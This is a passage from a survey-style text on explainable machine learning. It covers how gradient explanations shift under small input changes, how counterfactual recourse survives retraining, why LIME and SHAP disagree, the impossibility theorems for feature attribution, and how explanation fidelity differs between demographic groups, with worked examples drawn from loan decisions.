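Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect with geometry. On a hiking map, the uphill direction is always at right angles to the contour line. It hardly changes over a short walk along a gently curving contour, but it can turn by 90 degrees in one step where the contour bends sharply, even though the height stays the same. A network's output corresponds to height and its gradient to the uphill direction, in a landscape with one dimension for every pixel. They prove that the gradient's direction can change by at most the sharpest curvature nearby times the distance travelled along the contour.

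The contours of many networks have corners because the networks use ReLUs, components that output zero for any negative input and pass on any positive input unchanged. A ReLU's slope therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A deep network contains many ReLUs, so even a slight change to a picture can move it across several corners.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that image size matters, because tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up. Consistent with this, the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset were harder to disturb than the larger photographs. The paper's simplest illustration, a model that passes one weighted sum of the pixels through a curve, does not fully account for the changed maps. In such a model every pixel's score grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking never changes, and reordering the pixels takes a model with more than one layer.

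### Smoothing and what it costs

One remedy is to round off the corners. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU, for the explanation only, with the softplus function

(1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)).

A large β gives nearly the same function as the ReLU, while a small β gives a gentle bend. The bound on how far an explanation can change is proportional to β. With β around 1, the explanation maps for altered images were again close to the original maps.

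SmoothGrad, an older remedy, averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Dombrowski and colleagues found that it protected about as well as softplus but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network, while softplus needs one. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME both have a bounded Lipschitz constant. The bound rises with the model's steepest gradient and falls as the noise gets wider.

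SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.001 narrows the range of slopes for f from between −9 and 11 to between about −5 and 7. With a standard deviation of 0.003, the range is 0.89 to 1.11, so the explanation is almost constant.

The smoothed answer is more accurate for larger changes in the input than for very small ones. If an applicant raises x from 0 to 0.1, the output rises by 0.095, close to what a slope of 1 predicts. If she raises it from 0 to 0.001, the output rises by 0.0094, more than nine times the prediction. Smoothing is therefore sensible for someone planning a real change in her finances, but misleading for a developer trying to find and remove the ripple. Softplus has a similar drawback. With β = 1 it outputs 0.69 where the ReLU outputs 0, so the map describes a somewhat different network from the one that produced the decision.

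Developers can also smooth the model itself. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) lists several ways to obtain steadier gradients, including weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) find in theory that models that are smooth around an input tend to have stable explanations there. Smoothing the model avoids explaining a substitute for it, but it changes the model used to make decisions, so the developer has to recheck its accuracy.

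### When an explanation ought to change

An explainer can be perfectly stable and still be useless. One that returned "debt +9, income +6" for every applicant would have L = 0 everywhere. Explanations should also sometimes change when the input changes slightly. If a lender approves applicants with debt of 39.9% of income and refuses those with 40.1%, two people on either side of that threshold should get different explanations.

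*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that if an arbitrarily small change in a model's input can cause a large jump in its output, no explainer that tracks the model's behaviour there can also be stable. The theorem doesn't cover the bull mastiff example, where the predicted probability hardly changed.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue, in effect, that even in such cases the saliency method correctly measures the network's slope at both inputs, and that the network itself is fragile. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) reviews the dispute and notes that other researchers treat instability as a defect of the explainer. For Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging a model may want the explanation to show all its quirks, including reliance on background noise. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind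 the data needs the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

An applicant's needs are closer to the second kind, except that she should be told if a trivial correction to her file would have reversed the decision, no matter how unstable that makes the explanation.

Stability is also a poor guide to accuracy in practice. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on simple models for which correct scores were available. LIME was the least stable but the most accurate on two measures of similarity to the correct scores. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, points out that a method can also be stable but inaccurate if it keeps naming the same features over time although they have little influence on the output.

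### Separating the explainer from the model

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to keep a model's poor training from counting against the explainer. They compare explanations only between inputs that receive similar scores from the network for the predicted class. For each picture, they train a small image generator to produce lookalikes that meet this condition, then average the distance between the explanations.

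The new measure and an older one were tested on a good and a bad network trained on each of three datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest x-rays. The good x-ray network was right 94.5% of the time and the bad one 76.5%. The older measure, which compares each input with nearby training examples, ranked the explanation methods differently for the good and bad networks. Guided backpropagation, for example, came third on the good x-ray network and last on the bad one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both.

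A measure of the explainer alone should do that, but this doesn't prove that the measure succeeds, because a model can give two inputs the same score for different reasons. In the earlier example, x = 0 and x = 0.00314 have almost the same output, but their slopes differ by 20. Kiourti and colleagues' measure would penalize the gradient method for this difference, even though the gradient is correct at both points. Their condition on scores is also loose. Their illustrations allow raw scores to differ by up to 5, and a difference of 5 multiplies or divides the odds of a class by about 150 if the other classes' scores stay the same.

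An explainer that ignored the model would still do best on this measure, so the measure needs to be paired with a test of faithfulness. Kiourti and colleagues tested faithfulness by checking whether removing the features with high scores changed the output most. SmoothGrad, the second most stable method, did worst on this test. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, was less stable but did better. Kiourti and colleagues raise the possibility of a general trade-off between stability and faithfulness but do not establish one.

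Off-distribution inputs cause problems for SHAP and can also distort stability tests. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* therefore tests stability only with altered records that resemble real ones, and averages over them instead of looking for the worst. It applies this test to three explanation methods for neural networks on eight public tabular datasets. Its score always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to compare across datasets than L. But the paper also says that any good measure should rate explanations as more stable on realistic records than on unrealistic ones. That difference seems likely, but it should be tested rather than assumed.

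### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Retraining can change an explanation even if the applicant's record and the model's accuracy stay the same. Suppose debt and missed payments nearly always rise together in the lender's data. One training run may produce a model that relies on debt, and the next may produce a model with the same error rate that relies on missed payments. Both models refuse an applicant who has a lot of each. SHAP with independent filling would then correctly attribute the refusal to debt for the first model and to missed payments for the second.

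A Rashomon set is a set of models that perform about equally well on a task. These models can still disagree about individual decisions. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) retrained small neural networks on four datasets and found that changing only the random seed changed 4.6% of the predicted classes. This figure doesn't measure how often the reasons change in the other 95% of cases, where the decisions agree.

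Ozechi notes that an explanation should change after retraining if the relationship between the features and the outcome has changed. A lender that compares explanations before and after an update will need to know whether they differ because that relationship changed or only because the random seed did. Retraining several times on the old data with different seeds would show how much variation the seed alone produces.

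### Promises that expire

Retraining is a bigger problem for counterfactuals than for attributions, because people act on counterfactuals. A loan applicant who learns that she would have qualified with less debt may spend a year paying it down and still not qualify under the lender's new model. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) named this outcome an "unfortunate counterfactual event".

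A simple calculation shows why it should be common. The applicant in the earlier example has debt equal to 45% of her income, against a limit of 40%, so the smallest cut that would get her approved is 5 points, to exactly 40%. If retraining moves the cut-off at random around 40%, with a standard deviation of one point, she has only a 50% chance of approval when she returns. Cutting her debt to 38% would raise her chance to about 98%, but she would have to pay off 7 points instead of 5. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves that this trade-off between the effort a recommendation requires and its risk of failure holds more generally.

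Kostrzewa and Zięba measured the failures. They generated counterfactuals for up to 250 rejected cases per network, then tested each one against 200 changed versions of the network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The results for one method, APΔS, on breast cancer data show how much depends on the kind of change:

| Change to the network | Predictions changed, average over four datasets | Breast cancer counterfactuals that survived |
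|---|---|---|
| Small random shifts in the weights | 0.95% | 94% |
| New random seed | 4.57% | 11% |
| Different number or width of layers | 4.69% | 16% |

A new seed changed fewer than 5% of predictions but invalidated about 90% of these counterfactuals, because a counterfactual that makes the smallest possible change lies very close to the decision boundary. The APΔS guarantee covers only small shifts in the weights. Wachter's original method is not designed for durability, but it did better under a new seed, with 50% of its counterfactuals remaining valid.

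APΔS did worst on the breast cancer dataset. Across all eight kinds of change, 58.5% of its counterfactuals survived, compared with 94.7% on HELOC, a home equity loan dataset and the only one of the four about credit. Failure rates in practice could well be higher than on HELOC, because all the retraining data came from the same source as the original data, whereas lenders often retrain because their applicants or the economy have changed.

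### Making counterfactuals last

Three methods held up well under every kind of change that Kostrzewa and Zięba tested. RobX, the most reliable, generates random points around a proposed counterfactual and checks whether the current model gives them a high and steady probability of approval. If it doesn't, RobX moves the proposal towards a real approved case that passes the check. At least 99.4% of RobX's counterfactuals remained valid in every combination of dataset and change.

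BetaRCE trains models similar to those that might replace the current one, then searches for a nearby counterfactual that would very probably remain valid under such models. More than 91% of its counterfactuals remained valid in every combination tested. RNCE certifies that a counterfactual will remain valid under any change to the model's weights within a small range. At least 95% of its counterfactuals remained valid, even after retraining that the certificate doesn't cover, but Kostrzewa and Zięba warn that a different way of retraining could produce worse results.

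Survival rates can make a method look more reliable than it is if they leave out recommendations that failed before the model changed. On wine quality data, a method called ROAR-LIME had a survival rate of 93%, meaning that 93% of the counterfactuals that worked on the original model still worked after it changed. But 27% of its recommendations failed on the original model, so 68% of all its recommendations worked both before and after the change.

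More durable counterfactuals require the applicant to change more. Kostrzewa and Zięba measure the distance between a rejected case and its counterfactual by dividing each feature's change by that feature's typical spread and averaging over the features. On HELOC, a moderate setting of RobX required an average distance of 0.96. A strict setting required 1.37, or 43% more, and was no more reliable. The measure may not capture the real burden on the applicant, because it treats a typical change in any feature as equally difficult.

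Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, found the same waste on a larger scale. They split each of 39 datasets in half, using the first half to train a model and issue recommendations and the second to train possible replacements. Several algorithms kept recommending larger changes at stricter settings even after the survival rate had reached its maximum.

They also found that recommendations that stay valid when the model changes steer people towards profiles for which approvals far outnumber rejections. Models trained on similar data tend to agree about those profiles, but the profiles mostly reflect what the majority does. A self-employed applicant might be told to take a salaried job, even though a larger deposit would also have led the current model to approve her. The extra burden also differs between groups.

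### Sharing the burden with the lender

Ganesh and colleagues object that these methods make the applicant insure herself against a choice that the lender controls. They propose that the lender train several equally good replacements and deploy the one that honours the most past recommendations. If a recommendation has probability p of surviving under a randomly chosen model, the chance that at least one of k independently chosen models honours it is

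1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the applicant who cut her debt to exactly 40%, p is 0.5. With three models to choose from, the chance that at least one approves her is 87.5%, and with ten it is 99.9%, even though her debt is the same.

These figures apply to one applicant at a time, but the lender has to deploy a single model for everyone. If ten applicants each had an independent 50% chance of their recommendation surviving, all ten recommendations would survive under a given model with a probability of about one in a thousand, and choosing among ten models would raise that only to about 1%. In reality the chances are linked, since a more lenient cut-off helps everyone near it. In the experiments, choosing among ten models raised survival rates, and choosing among a hundred raised them further. The gain was largest where about half the recommendations would have survived anyway, and small where almost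 none would have.

The first bank's choice of model also doesn't protect an applicant who improves her finances and then applies to another bank. A larger reduction in debt would probably help her at both.

A lender could go further and promise to approve anyone who follows its advice within a fixed period, whatever the new model predicts. An applicant who did so would no longer risk rejection. But the promise could harm her if the lender retrained because the old model had underestimated defaults, since she would get a loan that the lender has new reason to think she cannot repay. Printing the time limit next to the recommendation would at least tell her how long she can rely on the promise.

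## Disagreement between methods and the proven limits of attribution

A lender that runs both LIME and SHAP on one refusal may get two different lists of reasons, even after removing the random noise from both. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed at American technology and finance companies, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

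### Measuring disagreement

All but one of the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the scores themselves, because LIME returns coefficients and SHAP returns shares of an output. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs, and Krishna and colleagues based their measures of disagreement on these comparisons.

Suppose one method's top three features are debt (+), income (+) and job tenure (+), while another's are debt (−), job tenure (+) and loan size (+). The lists share two features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only debt has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Only job tenure appears in both with the same sign, so sign agreement is also 1/3. No feature matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. Two further measures, standard rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, compare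 how the methods order any features the user selects.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. For tabular data, they trained four types of model on COMPAS records (4,937 defendants, seven features) and on German Credit (1,000 applicants, 20 features). They also used a network that sorts news sentences by topic and another that recognises objects in photographs.

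For the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Feature agreement scores looked better, but they overstate agreement here because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, and random lists would score 0.71 on average. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, and at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression.

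On the news sentences, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Newer studies also find that methods disagree. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that three versions of SHAP chose the same top ten features on German Credit, but LIME's top ten included only six of them. Two random lists of ten from the dataset's 20 features would share five on average. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis, found that SHAP and LIME picked very different features for the same courses. *MCIR* (2026) reported a rank correlation of 0.57 between a new measure of a feature's overall importance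 and LOCO, an older measure of how much predictions worsen without the feature. The paper warns against treating this correlation as a sign of correctness, because the two measures define importance differently.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, and asked which explanation they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in 7%.

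Their reasons had little to do with the model. In 33% of cases they preferred a method for its theory or because its paper was more recent, and in 23% they thought LIME and SHAP suited tabular data. In another 32%, they picked the explanation that better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky for a developer looking for errors, because an explanation that shows a model is using the wrong reasons will usually look wrong.

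Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two used some measure of faithfulness. But faithfulness measures can also conflict, which is the subject of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

### Different answers to different questions

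Two methods can disagree about a model even when both are right. Suppose a lender's risk score, in percentage points, is

0.2 × debt + 3 × missed payments,

where debt is a percentage of income. An applicant has debt of 45 and one missed payment. The average applicant has debt of 40 and half a missed payment.

| Method | Debt | Missed payments | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.2 | 3 | How much does one more unit add? |
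| Gradient × Input | 9 | 3 | How much does her value add, compared with zero? |
| SHAP, all applicants as background | 1 | 1.5 | How much does her value add, compared with the average? |

The main reason is debt in one row of the table and missed payments in the other two, even though the model is very simple and all the numbers are correct.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue that such differences are the main cause of the disagreement problem. They prove that eight popular methods all do the same thing, which is to fit a simple function g to the model f around an input x₀:

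g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ

Here ξ is a random disturbance to the input, and its distribution defines the neighbourhood in which g should match f. The loss ℓ measures how far g is from f. For all eight methods g is linear, and its coefficients are the explanation.

In Han and colleagues' account, the methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. SmoothGrad adds normally distributed noise to the input and compares slopes. The plain gradient is the limit of SmoothGrad as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input between zero and its actual size, and also compares slopes. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion switch features on and off and compare outputs. LIME here means the version that switches features off, which they treat separately from a version that adds noise to the feature values.

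This explains why Krishna and colleagues had earlier found, on the COMPAS data, that the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The methods in each pair agree because they use similar neighbourhoods.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best simple function over all inputs. In the earlier LIME example with a 40% debt limit, counting a refusal as 1, the output jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit, so every straight line is wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere. The flat line that fits debts between 42% and 48% is wrong by 1 below 40%. There is therefore no point in looking for the best explanation without first choosing a neighbourhood.

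The theorem is modest, since it amounts to the fact that a straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, and the account leaves out some popular methods, including Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. But the theorem matters for testing, because a test can favour one method just by resembling it. Han and colleagues checked whether changing supposedly unimportant features affected the output. Methods that switch or scale features did best when the test set features to zero, and SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when the test added noise.

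Methods also disagree because they fill in absent features differently, as the two sets of Shapley values for the district model showed. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines the same problem in flood detection from radar images, where scores depend on how a method covers up parts of the image. *GRANITE* (2026) adds interactions as another source of disagreement. These are effects that features have only in combination, and methods divide them differently. *GRANITE* searches for regions of the data where explanations agree and the choice of method therefore matters less.

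### Two models with the same score

Even a method that suits the question may not answer it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing for a common type of question.

Some people need to know how a model's output would change if one feature changed by a limited amount. For example, an applicant may want to know whether paying off some debt would help, and a developer may want to know whether a hospital's watermark affects the diagnosis from an x-ray.

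Suppose a model estimates risk from debt alone, and applicants' debts are spread evenly between 0% and 100% of income. Here are the estimates of two possible models, with straight lines between the points:

| Debt (% of income) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under model A (%) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Risk under model B (%) | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

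Both models have an average estimate of 14%, and both give 20% to an applicant whose debt is 50% of her income. Her SHAP score for debt is therefore +6 under either model. But if she cuts her debt to 40%, her estimated risk falls to 10% under model A and rises to 30% under model B. Someone who sees only the +6 cannot tell whether cutting her debt would lower or raise her estimated risk.

A score of zero can also mislead. Model A gives an applicant with debt of 44% a risk of 14%, equal to the average, so her score for debt is 0. But each percentage point of debt she pays off lowers her risk by one percentage point until her debt reaches 40%. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and others concluded, from Shapley values near zero, that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that this inference is invalid in general.

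### The theorem

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up as SHAP's do, to the output minus the background average:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear, in this paper's sense, if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), feature j gets the same score as it would if f_j were the whole model. SHAP with independent filling meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients for reasonably smooth models, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.

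The user wants to distinguish two possible behaviours of the model when feature j moves within a distance δ of its present value, for example rising and falling. She sees the attribution φ and decides on "falling" with probability h(φ), where h can be any rule at all. Bilodeau and colleagues measure its success by two numbers:

Spec = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ) over all models that rise
Sens = the lowest value of h(φ) over all models that fall

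Each is her chance of being right about the least favourable model of that kind. The theorem is that

Spec + Sens ≤ 1.

A coin toss reaches 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 without looking at the attribution.

The two debt models show why. Both produce the score +6, so the user's rule has the same probability p of deciding on "falling" for each. She is right about model A with probability 1 − p and about model B with probability p, which add up to 1. Her worst-case probabilities of being right can be no higher than these two, so they add up to at most 1.

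The rest of the proof shows that such a pair always exists. Bilodeau and colleagues fix any behaviour within distance δ, then tilt the line beyond that distance until the model's average output produces whatever score they want. The construction requires some background records beyond δ and a family of possible models flexible enough to include the tilted ones. Large enough ReLU networks meet the second condition.

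The theorem is about how little a user can infer from one method's scores. Sarpong and Commey read it as a proof that methods must disagree, but in the debt example SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give +6, as completeness requires.

The result matters for lending because researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method of this kind for writing refusal notices, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes. The method, which is SHAP with a single background record, divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among groups of related features, then reports the largest shares as the main reasons. The shares may sensibly describe how the applicant differs from the approved profile, but without further knowledge of the model, she cannot tell from them whether slightly less debt would help.

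### Does the worst case happen?

Model B is a strange way to assess loans, and a worst-case theorem does not show how often real models behave like that. Bilodeau and colleagues give two replies, one of which is a calculation for simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for certain backgrounds, the score and the slope have different signs at least a quarter of the time.

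In one experiment, researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The experiment probably understates how well SHAP can perform. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted that raising a feature would raise the output whenever the feature's score exceeded some threshold, a rule they took from published applications. In a linear model, however, an applicant with below-average debt gets a negative score for debt even if more debt would raise her risk. A user who allowed for this would do better on models that are close to linear. Integrated Gradients generally improved when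 the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average, as expected if this were part of the problem. The theorem is unaffected because it covers any rule for reading the scores.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply if the user already knows that the model is simple. If it is linear, for example, the user can work out the coefficients from the SHAP scores. A lender could also constrain its model so that estimated risk never falls as debt rises, which rules out model B. The applicant would then know that paying off debt cannot hurt her, but she would know this from the lender's guarantee, not from the SHAP score. The theorem still holds if the lender only limits how steeply the model's estimate can change.

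Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend this line of thought to other methods. They imagine a user who knows a model's general type and its prediction for one person, and who lists every model that fits. They call an explanation informative if it narrows this list to a less complex set of models, where complexity is roughly the set's ability to fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. The gradient is informative if the model is known to have small slopes and little curvature, but not if it could be any differentiable function.

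They conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" without a guarantee that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable, and they doubt that such explanations could satisfy the European Union's AI Act. This conclusion is too strong for counterfactual explanations. If the set of possible models is unrestricted, learning that "You would have been approved with $1,000 less debt" doesn't make that set less complex, but the statement is true of the lender's current model and the applicant can act on it. Their definition measures what an explanation reveals about the whole model, while the applicant needs to know the model's decision at only one point.

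The theorem also does not cover every attribution method. The gradient correctly describes how a model responds to sufficiently small changes in its input. Bilodeau and colleagues leave SHAP with conditional filling to future work, though they expect a similar result.

The most useful exception is to skip attribution and run the model on the change in question. The applicant with debt of 50% could learn what happens at 40% from a single query, which would distinguish model A from model B at once. More general questions take more queries. If an effect is visible in a share q of the range, then n random queries find it with probability

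1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A limit on how steeply the model's output can change keeps q from being tiny. Suppose the output can change by at most one percentage point for each point of the feature, and the developer wants to detect a one-point change in the output somewhere in a five-point range of the feature. Then q is at least 0.2, and 11 queries succeed at least 91% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would give a success rate above 90%.

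Direct queries require access to the model and a precise question. Like SHAP, they can also run the model on off-distribution inputs.

### Agreement as evidence

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) defends a version of the idea that explanation methods deserve more trust when they agree. It draws on the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". If several methods with different weaknesses give the same explanation, that explanation is less likely to be an artifact of any one method.

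Schuster and Boge also raise the main objection, which is that all the methods may be wrong together. They respond with two requirements. First, each method must give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones before its agreement with other methods counts. Second, the methods must stop agreeing when the cases or models differ. Schuster and Boge regard these conditions as necessary for trust but concede that consistency does not ensure correctness. They offer no new data on how often explanations that pass are right.

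The requirements detect some false agreement. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that LIME tended to name the same top feature for every model in a set of equally accurate ones, while SHAP's results varied more. LIME's consistency might reflect the method rather than the models, so an auditor could be wrong to take it as confirmation. But the datasets were fairly simple, so the models may really have shared a main feature.

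Explanation methods can agree because they rest on the same assumptions. In any model that adds up separate effects of its features, completeness and linearity together determine every score, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients must match if they use the same background. Their agreement on +6 in the debt example is no evidence about whether less debt would help. Similarly, when three versions of SHAP give the same top ten features on German Credit, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

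Explanation methods can also fail together in practice. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study by Saporta and others in which all seven saliency methods tested on chest x-rays performed significantly worse than radiologists. The comparison does not show whether the maps were unfaithful or the network relied on the wrong parts of the image, but either way they would have misled a doctor who used them to locate disease.

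Developers can deliberately produce agreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something to control during training. This could be worthwhile if it makes the model simpler, but agreement can then no longer serve as an independent check.

Correct explanations do not have to agree either. In the example with missed payments, the gradient and Gradient × Input give different main reasons, and both are right. Schuster and Boge compare only methods with the same goal, but their examples of goals, such as explaining an individual decision, are too broad to exclude this case. If the lender narrows the goal to a particular neighbourhood, loss and background, the remaining methods compute nearly the same thing, and their agreement mainly rules out programming errors and sampling noise.

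When explanation methods disagree, it helps to state the question the explanation needs to answer. If LIME identifies income as the main factor in an applicant's risk score and SHAP identifies debt, the lender can decide what the applicant needs to know, such as whether 10% more income or 10% less debt would lower her score more, and run the model once with each change to find out.

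## Explanations that serve some groups worse than others

A lender that has chosen an explanation method will usually check its average accuracy. That average can be high even when the explanations for one group of applicants are often wrong.

### How a 95% average hides a gap

Suppose a lender's model refuses people with long credit histories if their debt exceeds 40% of income, and people with short histories if it exceeds 30%. The lender explains its decisions with a stand-in model whose only rule is a 40% debt limit. The stand-in predicts approval for people with short histories and debt between 30% and 40% of income, but the real model refuses them.

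The lender has 800 applicants from a majority group and 200 from a minority. In each group, 20% have debts in that range, regardless of credit history. But only 10% of the majority have short credit histories, compared with 85% of the minority, many of whom moved to the country recently. The stand-in is therefore wrong about 2% of the majority and 17% of the minority.

| Group | Applicants | Decisions matched | Surrogate fidelity |
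|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Minority | 200 | 166 | 83% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines two measures of such a gap. The first subtracts the worst-served group's fidelity from the overall fidelity, which gives 12 percentage points here. The second is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups, here 15 points. Overall fidelity only loosely limits either measure. If all 50 errors had fallen on the minority, its fidelity would have been 75%, or zero if the minority had been only 50 people.

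### The first measurements

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets and explained them with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of stand-in for the whole model. For LIME, they compared the yes-or-no answer of the fitted linear function with the model's own answer. These are the average differences between groups, in percentage points:

| Data and prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
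|---|---|---|---|
| Census, income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law students, passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care, death | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Defendants, reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Explanations of the neural network trained on law student data had a fidelity 21.4 points lower for the worst-served racial group than overall. Global surrogate models, which approximate the whole model, had gaps of up to 13.5 points on the same measure.

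The larger group can get the worse explanations, as men did in the census data. The worse-served sex was 6.9 points below average, a third of the 20.6-point difference between the sexes. With two groups, that fraction equals the better-served group's share of the data, and women make up about a third of this dataset. Part of the reason may be that few of the women earned more than $50,000, so an explainer that predicted a low income for every woman would seldom be wrong. The gap shrinks to 3.0 points on a measure of how well LIME ranks people by their chance of a high income, which such guessing would not improve.

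SHAP had no gap between groups, but only because its scores add up to the model's output by construction for every group. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanation to a few features, as lenders usually do. Their significance tests add little to these figures because neither measure can be negative, so five runs that each show a gap above zero, however small, are enough to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level.

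Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction and an explanation. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how often the officer decided correctly about men and women. They estimate that unfair explanations would cause over 200 wrong decisions among the about 60,000 people who apply to American law schools each year. The estimate depends on assumptions about how explanations influence people, which they took from experiments on a different task.

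Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, looked at more aspects of quality. They applied six explanation methods to models trained on German Credit, COMPAS and a set of student records, and compared explanation quality between men and women or between racial groups. Of 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about eight. But each comparison used only five average values per group, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.008, and none of the 30 would remain significant after a strict correction for running 162 tests.

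Stability under small input changes differed significantly between groups in 5 of 36 comparisons, and consistency between reruns differed significantly in 1 of 36. Integrated Gradients and SHAP showed differences most often. This is compatible with the zero for SHAP in the other study because Dai and colleagues measured fidelity differently. They added noise to all but the five highest-scoring features and recorded how much the model's output changed. A large change means the explanation left out something important, which can happen even when the scores add up perfectly.

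### What the remedies achieved

Dai and colleagues tested no remedy, but Balagopalan and colleagues tried several. They first retrained LIME's linear functions with extra weight on the cases the first attempt got wrong. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the reoffending data, and some gaps of one to two points remained. Rebalancing the training data so that every group was the same size did little to narrow the gaps for decision trees, and it substantially widened the gap for logistic regression on the intensive care data.

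The credit history example suggests why rebalancing can fail. With equal numbers from both groups, 47.5% of applicants have short histories. A single limit of 40% still matches more decisions than a limit of 30%, so the stand-in's rule does not change and the gap stays at 15 points. Weighting the minority more heavily could lower the limit to 30%, but fidelity would then be 97% for the minority and 82% for the majority. Removing the gap without creating another requires a second rule for short histories.

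Changing the model being explained had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the law school network to make its predictions depend less on race. The accuracy gap for decision trees that imitated it fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in ranking quality rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six explanation methods to five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and compared explanations of sentences about men with those of sentences about women. Of 5,040 runs, 72.4% showed a significant difference, and in 54.8% of runs the difference was at least 0.2 standard deviations. They call a difference of that size considerable, though by the usual convention 0.2 to 0.5 is small.

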